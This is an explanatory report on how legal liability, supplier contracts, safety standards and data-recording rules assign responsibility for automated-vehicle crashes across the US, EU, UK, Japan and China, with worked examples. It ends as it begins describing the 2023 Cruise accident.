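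The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would not change this. It would require manufacturers to submit safety cases and would override state bans on making such vehicles, but would neither create liability rules nor protect a company that complied with it from lawsuits. Representative Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February, and a House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on party lines. In May it was still before the full Energy and Commerce Committee, and the National Law Review expected changes. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, puts more emphasis on limiting where such cars may operate.

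### Japan's argument about punishment

Japan's debate is unusual because the bereaved took part in it. The Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules* (2024) contains the minutes of a government panel's April 2024 meeting. A member named Harada explained that Japanese traffic law consists mostly of duties for drivers, backed by criminal penalties. Without a driver, these duties apply to nobody, but the legislature could transfer them to the car's user or to the manufacturer. Harada worried that criminal penalties could discourage manufacturers from making driverless cars, because a company that makes very many of them would risk prosecution on a scale that no driver faces.

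For accidents whose cause is hard to establish, Harada sketched a compensation fund. Users would contribute because they benefit from the cars, manufacturers because they create risk, and the state because it runs the roads and approves the vehicles. An independent body would study each accident, but only to adjust the following year's contributions. Manufacturers with safer cars would pay less. Harada conceded that the system would be expensive and not very feasible.

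A compensation fund would pay victims without first establishing who was at fault. But the consequences a company faces would depend less on its own decisions, and nobody in particular would have to explain those decisions.

Mr Matsunaga, who lost his wife and daughter in April 2019 when an elderly driver confused the pedals, spoke for an association of bereaved families. He wants automated cars to spread because human drivers forget or ignore the rules. But he said the public would not accept a system in which engineers and manufacturers faced no criminal punishment for cars that could not follow traffic law. He would not want anyone prosecuted if a car crashed despite obeying the law. Takahashi, another member of the panel, largely agreed.

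This would give engineers a clear rule, at least where the law is precise, as with speed limits and red lights. Much of traffic law is vaguer. A programmer can't work out from a duty to drive with due care how early the car should slow down for a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the situation in Tempe.

### The European Union's new law on defective products

European product liability law dates from the 1980s, according to the Czech motoring article *Od prosince ručí automobilky za správnou funkci asistentů. Dokazování ale nebude jednoduché* (Auto.cz). Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write the directive into national law. A car that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030.

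The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn or acquire new features after sale. If drivers of a Level 2 car predictably stop watching the road, the car may be found defective despite a warning in the manual.

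Software now counts as a product, whether it comes installed in a car or over a network, so a developer that sells driving software is a manufacturer with its own liability. A company whose camera or chip makes the finished car defective is also liable. Auto.cz overlooks this when it writes that only the carmaker pays for a neglected security update. The carmaker's liability continues after the sale for as long as it controls the software. Even if the car was sound when it left the factory, the carmaker is liable for a defect that came from a later update, or from the lack of an update that safety required.

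The directive also helps with proof. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as development records and vehicle data. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

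If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company may rebut each of these presumptions, so Auto.cz's comparison to a presumption of guilt is too strong. The article also plausibly predicts that cars will watch their drivers more closely, to give manufacturers evidence against drivers in a dispute.

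#### One claim, from the injured rider to the software supplier

Suppose a carmaker puts a Level 3 car on the market in March 2027. A developer sold it the driving software and writes the updates, which the carmaker releases. In 2029 an update reduces the distance at which the software recognises a stationary motorcycle at dusk from 90 metres to 60. That October the car, travelling at 100 km/h, issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat does not react. About two seconds after the request, the car hits a motorcycle that has broken down in its lane. The rider, Ines, suffers losses of €500,000.

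Ines would probably claim first from the insurer of the car's owner, and that insurer could later pursue the companies in her place. She may also sue the companies herself. The carmaker and the developer are jointly and severally liable, so each owes her the whole €500,000, although she can collect it only once. She sues the carmaker because she knows its name. If it were based outside the EU, she could sue the importer.

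She presents the police report and photographs, and the court orders the carmaker to hand over the test results for the update, with protection for trade secrets. The results show the change from 90 metres to 60. If the car needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs

27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 7) = 69 metres

to stop. Before the update it would have stopped in time. Afterwards it hit her at about 40 km/h.

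The carmaker replies that the driver ignored the request. Two seconds is far too short to expect a response, but even if the driver had ignored a proper request, the carmaker would owe Ines just as much, because the directive does not let a third party's fault reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The carmaker may try to recover something from the driver under national law, but only Ines's own fault, such as leaving her lights off, could reduce her claim. In the Florida case, by contrast, the driver's fault reduced the compensatory damages that Tesla had to pay.

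The carmaker also cannot argue that the car was safe in 2027, because it released the update. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence, and the developer's test results would defeat it here anyway.

The carmaker pays Ines €500,000 and seeks reimbursement from the developer. The directive gives it a right of recourse but leaves national law to decide how the two companies split the cost. Their contract will usually matter most. If it caps the developer's liability at €200,000, the carmaker may have to bear the other €300,000. The cap cannot bind Ines, who could have collected the whole sum from the developer.

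The developer may also avoid liability entirely, because a component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. For example, the carmaker may have received complaints about needless braking and told the developer to make the software ignore faint objects. If an email proves this, the carmaker bears the full cost. If the developer made the change on its own initiative, the carmaker should recover at least part of the money from it.

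If a carmaker has agreed by contract to waive recourse against a small software company, it cannot later reclaim from that company the compensation it paid a victim. This may help start-ups win customers, but the company that wrote the faulty code may then pay nothing unless the victim sues it directly.

The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions are meant to help injured people. A carmaker in a dispute with its supplier has to rely on ordinary court procedure and whatever access its contract provides. If it never secured access to the developer's records, it may owe the full sum without being able to prove who introduced the fault.

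### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 hardly applies to cars directly, so Ines could not base her claim on it. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight, do not bind companies that build AI safety components for vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Commission must take these duties into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

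### Who answers for a missed takeover request?

Suppose a Level 3 car issues its takeover request in good time, the driver does not respond, and somebody gets hurt. The rows for Britain and China assume that their new rules are in force. EU law does not settle who commits an offence, so the last row uses Germany as an example.

| Where | Who answers for the driving? | Who compensates the injured person? |
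|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The user in charge, once the transition period has ended; the self-driving entity if the car did not cope safely | The car's insurer, which can reclaim the money from whoever was responsible |
| China (draft) | The manufacturer or importer while the system is on; probably the driver if it has switched off | Unsettled; the general rules on crashes and defective products apply |
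| United States | Depends on the state | The driver, the manufacturer or both, depending on the state and the court |
| Japan | The driver, who must be able to take over at once | Usually the car's owner, through compulsory insurance |
| European Union (Germany) | The driver, who must take over without delay when asked | The owner's insurer; also the carmaker and the software developer, each for the full amount, if a defect contributed |

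## How can carmakers and suppliers write down who is responsible for what?

The carmaker's chance of recovering Ines's €500,000 from the developer depends largely on documents the two companies signed years before the crash. These documents can also prevent crashes, because engineers who have to write a company's name beside every task sometimes find one that nobody is doing.

### The development interface agreement

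Carmakers and their suppliers commonly work to ISO 26262, an international standard on functional safety, meaning safety when electronics or software fail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. When a customer and a supplier share the development of a safety-related part, they must make a development interface agreement. Each side appoints a safety manager, and together they divide the tasks, list the documents they will exchange and agree how to report problems to each other. A developer may sign a similar agreement with its chip maker, and the carmaker may never see it.

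The division of work depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (*S*, up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where it matters (*E*, up to 4) and for controllability (*C*, up to 3). Controllability is an estimate of how many drivers could still avoid harm. Class 1 means at least 99 per cent of them, class 2 at least 90 per cent, and class 3 fewer than that. If no rating is zero, engineers can use a simple sum as shorthand for the standard's table:

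*S* + *E* + *C*

A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest. A total of 9 puts it at level C, 8 at B and 7 at A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault could steer a car out of its lane at motorway speed. It scores 3 for severity because it could kill, and 4 for exposure because motorway driving is common. If 95 per cent of attentive Level 2 drivers could correct the car in time, it scores 2 for controllability, making a total of 9. A Level 3 driver reading a magazine could not, so the controllability score rises to 3 and the total to 10. The steering motor is the same in both cars, but its supplier has to analyse and test it more rigorously for the Level 3 car. A carmaker that turns a Level 2 system into a Level 3 system therefore has to reopen its agreements with suppliers, who may otherwise not know that the driver no longer has to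 watch the road.

Companies usually attach a table to the agreement, often called a RASIC matrix. For each task, its letters show who is responsible for doing the work (R), who approves the result (A), who supports the work with labour or data (S), whom the others must inform (I) and whom they must consult before deciding (C). Each task should have exactly one R, because two responsible companies can each wait for the other to do the work.

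A matrix of this kind names companies, but the tracing condition requires a person who understands the system and expects to answer for it. Each company therefore needs its own list of the people who fill the roles the matrix assigns to it, and has to update the list when they change jobs.

### Parts that are older than the car

Suppliers often design a part before any carmaker has ordered it. Mobileye, for example, could not have designed a separate chip to suit each of its 27 customers. ISO 26262 allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a vehicle, designs the part for it, and lists its assumptions in a safety manual that comes with the part. For a camera, these assumptions of use might be that the wiper keeps the glass in front of it clean and that another computer checks several times a second whether the camera is still sending pictures.

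The buyer then has to confirm that every assumption holds in its own car. If one does not, the buyer can change the car, ask for a change to the part, or add a safeguard elsewhere. An assumption of use thus makes the buyer responsible for something the supplier cannot guarantee, and a manual may contain hundreds of them. In *Structuring Contract Provisions for Risks Arising from Automated Driving Systems*, the law firm Miller Canfield advises carmakers and traditional suppliers to assess the defect risks of components from new entrants to the market. Newcomers may be less aware of what carmakers normally expect, and so may leave out the assumptions that would surprise a carmaker.

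Some of the most important assumptions concern the driver. Mobileye says Musk had confirmed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. If Mobileye had written this into the manual for its chip and Tesla's engineers had signed it off, Reuters might have had something to verify in 2016. Tesla could still have released the hands-free mode, but someone there would first have had to record that the assumption no longer held.

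### Hazards without a fault

In Tempe, the Uber car's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions because its programmers had written it that way, and nothing in the car broke. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with systems that perform as designed when the design is inadequate, which ISO 26262 does not cover. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

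The standard sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for conditions that could make the system react harmfully, such as low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and then improve the system or restrict where it works. Test drives and simulations should reveal hazardous situations that engineers didn't know about, and the search continues after the car goes on sale. Engineers also look for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 3 driver napping because the car drives so well.

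Companies find it harder to divide responsibility for these hazards than for faults. A chipmaker is responsible for a broken chip, but an inadequate design often results from combining two parts that each meet their specification. A development interface agreement that covers only faults leaves open who looks for unknown situations, who pays for the test drives, and who decides when the search is sufficient.

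The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles makes the same division between "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for everything else, including foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer's analysis must also cover occupants and remote operators who misunderstand the system. The manufacturer must tell the approval authority how each sensor may be installed, including the materials around it and the permitted error in its angle, and report any change. The authority therefore learns some of the assumptions of use that only the buyer and supplier would otherwise know.

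### The safety case

All of this is used in the safety case. Its main claim might be that a car poses no unreasonable risk on motorways at up to 130 km/h. An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, for example that the car recognises stationary vehicles in time and that it can stop safely if nobody takes over. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result or an analysis. A supplier's evidence usually supports one of these smaller claims, so a gap in the supplier's work should show up as a claim without evidence.

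Arthur D. Little's *Safety on the move* notes that ISO 26262 requires a safety case but prescribes little of its content, which can leave suppliers uncertain what to deliver. Two later documents give more guidance. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. It is a technical specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

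Companies need an argument because they cannot prove safety by mileage alone. A footnote in the Commission's 2022 regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as an indicative target for the whole system. If a fleet has driven *T* hours without a death, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about

3 / *T*

To show that it meets the target, a company would therefore need 30 million hours without a death. A thousand taxis driving 16 hours a day would take about five years to reach that total, and the developer would have changed the software many times by then.

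UL 4600 therefore calls for companies to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road. In October 2026 the European Commission told the UN working group on automated driving about tests of several such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, which is good for such a simple measure. But the crashes involved human drivers, and automated cars may fail in ways that distance does not capture.

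### What regulators now require

Shipping companies have had to maintain safety management systems since 1998, and aviation followed. Vehicle regulators are now applying the idea to automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 is based on a safety case and a safety management system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation that accompanied Regulation No. 185. An authority may audit the company, ask for demonstrations or require more tests if it doubts a claim.

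The Commission's 2022 regulation shows what such a system involves. The manufacturer must document how it sets requirements, tests them, tracks failures and approves releases. It must also carry out independent internal audits, for example every two years. A company representative signs a declaration that the system complies, and the authority's certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer that applied for approval remains responsible for the safety of the automated driving system throughout its life, even after the authority has accepted the remaining risk.

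#### Duties towards suppliers

The manufacturer must also make "suitable arrangements" with its suppliers so that their safety management complies. The regulation gives contracts, clear interfaces and quality management as examples. A development interface agreement is a natural way to show compliance, but it is not compulsory. UN Regulation No. 157 has almost the same clause for Level 3 lane keeping.

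The list of what suppliers must have is shorter than the manufacturer's own:

| Process | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Documented design, testing and release | Yes | Yes |
| Communication between safety and cybersecurity departments | Yes | Yes |
| Periodic internal audits | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting data on incidents in cars on the road | Yes | Not required |
| Closing safety gaps after sale, with updates if necessary | Yes | Not required |

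The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended this 2022 text. The division makes sense for a maker of brake discs but less so for a developer that writes every update, because after the sale the manufacturer may depend on a company with no regulatory duty to watch for problems. The contract has to fill this gap, as it does for the software that Bosch and CARIAD now maintain separately.

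#### Who is the manufacturer?

All these duties fall on "the manufacturer", which the EU's 2018 vehicle approval law defines as the person or company responsible to the authority for every aspect of the approval, even if it doesn't take part in every stage of design and construction. A contract with a developer can't change the manufacturer's responsibilities to the authority.

It is less clear who the manufacturer is when one company builds a truck and another company's software drives it, or when the vehicle is sold where there is no approval process. Whichever company is the manufacturer has to vouch for the other's work: the truck maker for software that it may be unable to inspect, or the developer for brakes that it did not build. GlobalAutoRegs' list of the working group's documents includes a paper that Japan submitted in January 2026 on defining "manufacturer" in the guidance to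 the global rules. The guidance can clarify the term but cannot assign duties to anybody new, because it is meant to explain the requirements "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the May draft. The 13 November version went to the World Forum's session that month and covers definitions, safety management and the structure of the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

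The British proposal to approve driving systems separately would change the division of responsibility more. Regulators already approve lamps, tyres and glazing this way, so the supplier answers for the part and the carmaker for fitting it properly. The paper acknowledges that the requirements for a driving system would be difficult to split, and suggests that both companies could share the safety management requirements. A driving system also has far more assumptions of use than a tyre, which has few enough that most can be printed on its sidewall. The value of the developer's approval would therefore depend on how well it listed those conditions.

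#### Rules still under construction

Regulators are still revising the rules on safety management. In May 2026 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers approved under Regulation No. 157 show at least every three years that their system still complies (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)). The responsible working party adopted amendments to these provisions in September. For the next phase of the global rules, the Commission has proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would have been useful when Waymo's cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco. The United Kingdom has also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer could neglect them without any authority noticing.

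Responsibility is also harder to assign when a system is trained as a single network. Japan warned the working group in October that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash involving such a system. Two suppliers also can't divide responsibility by parts of the network, so their agreement would have to divide the work by task, such as collecting data, labelling it, training and testing. The Netherlands has proposed that companies maintain an "AI management system" covering these tasks, changes to the model and monitoring on the road. Companies would then not need a new approval for each update of the model, which would save time but leave the authority dependent on the company's own judgement of which updates are harmless.

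#### The American objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and technology companies in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but opposed turning parts of it directly into American safety standards. These standards set measurable requirements that manufacturers certify their vehicles meet. The Alliance objected that rules on safety management and safety cases regulate a company's internal processes rather than its vehicles. It argued that such rules set no minimum level of safety and are "inherently dependent on the personnel and judgment involved", a problem it said an outside reviewer cannot fix.

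The objection is partly right, since a company can have excellent documents and a bad car. But the Alliance also rejected the regulation's requirement that the system drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, because nobody can yet measure this. It would prefer objective tests of specific scenarios. The Uber crash shows the weakness of relying on such tests alone, because a test with a pedestrian on a crosswalk would not have covered someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The Alliance suggested that NHTSA could put documentation and reporting duties in a separate type of regulation, which would preserve self-certification and still require companies to write the documents.

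### Who must notice that the driver is asleep?

Suppose a carmaker is developing a Level 3 car for motorway driving at up to 130 km/h. A developer sells it the driving software, and a specialist supplier sells it a camera unit that monitors the driver. The supplier sells the same unit to six other carmakers. A sleeping driver may not respond to a takeover request, so the car has to detect that he is asleep and wake him.

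The unit measures how much of the time the driver's eyes are closed. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the car treats him as asleep. The supplier tests two settings:

| Threshold | Sleeping drivers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 per cent | One in 20 hours |
| High | 80 per cent | One in 200 hours |

If a driver falls asleep once in every 2,000 hours of automated driving, the low threshold produces 100 false alarms for each time he falls asleep, and the high threshold produces ten. Customers will hate the low threshold, and many will learn to ignore the alarm. But if 100,000 cars each drive themselves for 100 hours a year, their drivers will fall asleep 5,000 times a year. The high threshold will miss 1,000 of these cases, and the low threshold will miss 250.

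No measurement can settle this choice, because it weighs customers' patience against the risk to other road users. The carmaker should make it, since it knows its customers and applies for the approval. The supplier can provide the error rates, and the developer has to know the result because its software relies on it. The three companies could divide the whole task as follows:

| Task | Carmaker | Software developer | Monitoring supplier |
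|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how many sleeping drivers the unit misses at each threshold | A | I | R |
| Choose the threshold | R, A | C | S |
| Decide where the camera sits | R, A | I | C |
| Pass the driver's state from the unit to the driving software | R, A | C | S |
| Decide when the car warns, requests a takeover or stops | A | R | C |
| Test everything together with ordinary drivers | R, A | S | S |
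| Explain the limits to buyers | R, A | C | C |
| Release updates | R, A | S | S |
| Look for missed cases in cars on the road | R, A | S | S |
| Correct faults in the unit and warn its other buyers | I | I | R, A |

Where the carmaker holds both R and A, it should assign them to different people so that nobody approves their own work. The last row protects people at risk from other vehicles that use the same unit. If the carmaker finds that the unit misses drivers with drooping eyelids, only the supplier knows which six other companies use it and need to be told.

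#### The assumption nobody owns

The matrix looks complete, but the supplier's safety manual contains an assumption of use that requires the buyer to check the confidence score sent with each reading. The buyer must disregard the reading when the score is low, for instance when dark glasses hide the driver's eyes. The developer's driving software accepts only "available" or "not available", so the carmaker's engineers write a short program that converts each reading into one of these values and drops the score.

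The supplier thinks the buyer checks the score, as the manual requires. The carmaker's engineers think the driving software allows for uncertain readings. The developer thinks somebody has already verified the value it receives.

A driver falls asleep behind dark glasses. The unit estimates that his eyes are open and classifies the swaying of his head as deliberate movement, so the car registers two signs that he is available and does not try to wake him. Twenty minutes later it reaches roadworks and issues a takeover request. If the alarm does not wake him, the car will stop on the motorway, possibly in a lane of moving traffic. Every part has worked as designed, and each company has done everything the matrix assigned to it.

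The documents offer several chances to find the mistake beforehand. The simplest is to compare two lists:

unowned assumptions = assumptions in the suppliers' manuals − assumptions that appear among some company's requirements

If the manual contains 180 assumptions and the engineers can match 179 of them to a requirement, the unmatched one is about the confidence score. Anyone carrying out the ISO 21448 analysis should also have listed dark glasses as a triggering condition and asked what the car would do. To support the claim that the car recognises an unavailable driver, the safety case would need test results for drivers in dark glasses, and there are none.

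The developer's mistake is harder to find, because it never wrote down that it expected a verified value. Comparing lists reveals only assumptions that someone has written down. The carmaker therefore has to ask the developer for its assumptions too, even though the developer receives the signal. An engineer could then compare "The value we receive has been verified" with "the buyer must verify the value" and would see that neither company verifies it.

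The companies then add a row, "Treat the driver as unavailable when the camera cannot see his eyes", with an R for the developer, an A for the carmaker and an S for the supplier. Under this rule, people who drive in sunglasses will get more warnings. The carmaker could accept this or pay for a camera that sees through most sunglasses.

### Where the paperwork fails

A matrix can also make things worse by spreading a task over too many companies. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20 per cent of the serious errors in a test report. Three such reviewers working independently would together miss only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But if each relaxes because two others are checking, and misses 60 per cent, together they miss 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, which is more than the one reviewer misses alone. In the matrix above, the row on missed cases in service is the most exposed to this, because all three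 companies take part and none of them learns of a sleeping driver unless it looks for such cases.

Interface agreements are also confidential. Carmakers do not want competitors to know their thresholds, and suppliers do not want one customer to see another's terms. The Commission's 2022 regulation handles this by letting the manufacturer keep the most sensitive analyses, which it must open to inspection, while the authority keeps the main documents. Both must keep their documents for at least ten years after production of the model ends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that even the authority's access could put trade secrets at risk.

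Most of the standards are voluntary. No American law requires a carmaker to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600. NHTSA may include chapters on safety management and safety cases in its new guidance, but the guidance will be voluntary too. A contract can make a standard binding between two companies, so a large carmaker can impose it on a small supplier. A small carmaker that buys from a powerful developer may have to accept whatever documents the developer offers.

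Companies keep their agreements private, so there is little public evidence of how well they work, and most of it comes from failures. After the Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo needed less than nine months to settle which system's braking commands took priority, a question that a thorough interface agreement would have raised before the car went on the road. An older case, which predates ISO 26262 and involved no automation, shows what can go wrong even when the documents exist. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas reported to General Motors' board on an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and power steering and disabling the airbags. The supplier, Delphi, had told GM in 2002 that the switch turned more easily than the specification allowed, and a GM engineer had approved it anyway. In 2006 he approved a stronger version without giving it a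 new part number, which helped keep GM's investigators from finding the cause for years. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The records also helped Valukas establish who had approved what, which would have been much harder with a verbal arrangement. Supporters of interface agreements can fairly add that successful agreements go unnoticed, since nobody investigates a crash that did not happen. But the supplier reported the problem, GM approved the part, and the approval was on file, so even a correct responsibility matrix would not have stopped that switch unless somebody at GM other than the engineer had read what he signed.

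## What records show who was in control, and who holds them?

A responsibility matrix shows who should have made a decision. After a crash, investigators also need to know what the car and the driver did, and in an automated car most of that evidence is electronic. To reconstruct a handover, they need to know whether the system was on, when and why it issued a takeover request, and whether the driver responded, overrode the system or did nothing. They also need to know which software version was running at the time, because the company may have replaced it before anyone examines the car.

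The UN group that writes the recording rules also wants the stored data to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver, according to *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, a presentation by one of the group's chairs (Doherty, 2021).

### Two recorders

Most new cars have an event data recorder, or crash recorder. It continuously overwrites sensor readings in temporary memory and saves the last few seconds of readings when the car crashes. The rule on EUR-Lex requires the recorder to store any sensor failure, so investigators can tell a broken sensor from one that detected nothing.

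The crash recorder was designed for cars that people drive. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore also requires Level 3 lane-keeping cars to have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs each change of control with its date, time and reason.

| | Crash recorder | Automated-driving storage under Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An airbag firing, or a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds | Any listed event, with or without a crash |
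| What it stores | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belts, force of the impact | System on or off, takeover requests, driver overrides, suppressed driver inputs, emergency and minimal risk manoeuvres, severe failures, collisions |
| Period covered | About 5 seconds before the impact and a fraction of a second after | Months; a footnote mentions 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |
| When data disappear | A later crash may overwrite them, unless an airbag fired | The oldest entries go first once the memory is full |

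In the earlier example, a driver takes the wheel 7 seconds after a takeover request and hits a motorcycle 3 seconds later. The crash recorder covers only the last 5 seconds before the collision, so it misses the request. The automated-driving storage should have entries for the request at 0 seconds, the driver's override at 7 seconds and the collision at 10 seconds. Neither device records whether he looked in the mirror. A court that relied on these entries alone would see that he took over in good time, and might not ask whether he understood the traffic around him.

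The crash recorder may also miss a collision with a pedestrian completely. If a car of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* hits a person of mass *m* and carries them along, its speed falls by about

*v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

When a 1,800-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram person at 50 km/h, the impact changes the car's speed by less than 2 km/h, far below the 8 km/h threshold that triggers the recorder. Unless an airbag or a device such as a pop-up bonnet deploys, the recorder may save nothing. The automated-driving storage would at least log the collision if the car detected it.

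The list of events in Regulation No. 157 is written for cars with a driver inside. It has no entry for a remote agent's input to a robotaxi, such as a wrong answer about whether a vehicle is a school bus. Regulation No. 185, whose objection period has not yet ended, covers robotaxis and has its own annex on data storage. In a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden's representative asked whether the older rules would be brought into line with the new ones. Until they are, two Level 3 cars on the same motorway could keep different records. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, further work on crash recorders is due in March 2027 and November 2028.

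The UN group on automated driving also lists data storage, deactivation and switching from automated driving to driver assistance among its unfinished topics (GlobalAutoRegs). If a Level 3 system switched to Level 2, a log that recorded only "automated driving off" would not show whether the driver was steering or was now supposed to supervise the system, perhaps without having noticed the change.

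Police officers at the roadside need to know who was in control before anyone has downloaded a log. AAMVA (2026), which represents American state vehicle and licensing authorities, suggested that governments consider a global standard for indicating that an automated driving system is on.

### Which software was running?

A remote update can change who decided how a car behaves. Suppose a car leaves the factory with a braking threshold chosen by one engineer. In March 2029, the software developer replaces it with a threshold chosen by another engineer, and the carmaker releases the update overnight without the owner noticing. Investigators should question the first engineer if the car crashes before the update, or the second engineer and whoever at the carmaker approved the release if it crashes afterward.

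UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have an audited process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extension or a new approval. The regulation also provides for an identification number that links the software to a particular approval. For lane keeping, for example, the number refers to the software approved under Regulation No. 157. Each entry in the automated-driving data storage must make it possible to identify the software present at the time. UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems also contain a section on software identification.

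However, the number has to change only if the update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars may therefore show the same number while running different code, if the manufacturer judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. The manufacturer must keep a record of the exact versions, but investigators have to ask for it. This matters most for small changes that nobody expected to be dangerous, such as a slightly later warning. AAMVA proposed that manufacturers document software updates and the reasons for them in a central international database. Investigators could then at least look up why a threshold changed, without relying on an engineer's memory.

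### What companies report after a sale

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 2026 global rules require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles after sale, for the whole life of the vehicle, and to report what they find. The European Commission has proposed wording that would link incident reporting to incident analysis and later updates (GlobalAutoRegs). The duty falls on the manufacturer, so a software developer or camera supplier learns of an incident only if the manufacturer tells them.

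Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what the storage system in automated vehicles should record. They wanted the data to support both safety monitoring and incident investigation. An investigator wants every detail of one crash, while an authority looking for trends needs the same few facts from every car, so data designed for one purpose may suit the other poorly.

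In the United States, NHTSA relies on a standing order it first issued in 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
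| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the car crashed alone or hit something | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The order also counts a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not turn on. This covers a driver who believes the car is steering when it is not. NHTSA chose the 30-second window to allow for handovers and confusion about who is driving. The window in UN Regulation No. 171 is five seconds. The longer window is better because a driver who crashes 10 seconds after a takeover may still be working out what is happening, and a five-second limit would leave that crash out of the statistics.

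The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin hit nobody, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that reports on near misses would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA also declined to collect total mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Without mileage, ranking companies by their number of reports penalises those that drive the most.

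NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026 and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. One commenter had asked the agency to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but NHTSA refused because reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's oversight.

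#### Do suppliers have to report?

The order names 106 companies, including suppliers such as Aptiv, Bosch, Mobileye and NVIDIA. Software counts as equipment, so a company that supplies part of a driving system may have to report a crash of a car it did not build. Since the 2025 amendments, however, a company need not report a crash that another company has already reported unless it has materially different information.

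A supplier can look up crashes in NHTSA's public database, which the agency updates monthly. But the reporting company may claim confidentiality for the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. So a monitoring supplier whose unit failed could find the crash without learning which version was running. Tesla used this option in 2025 to withhold the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in Austin.

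### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had permission in 2023 to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

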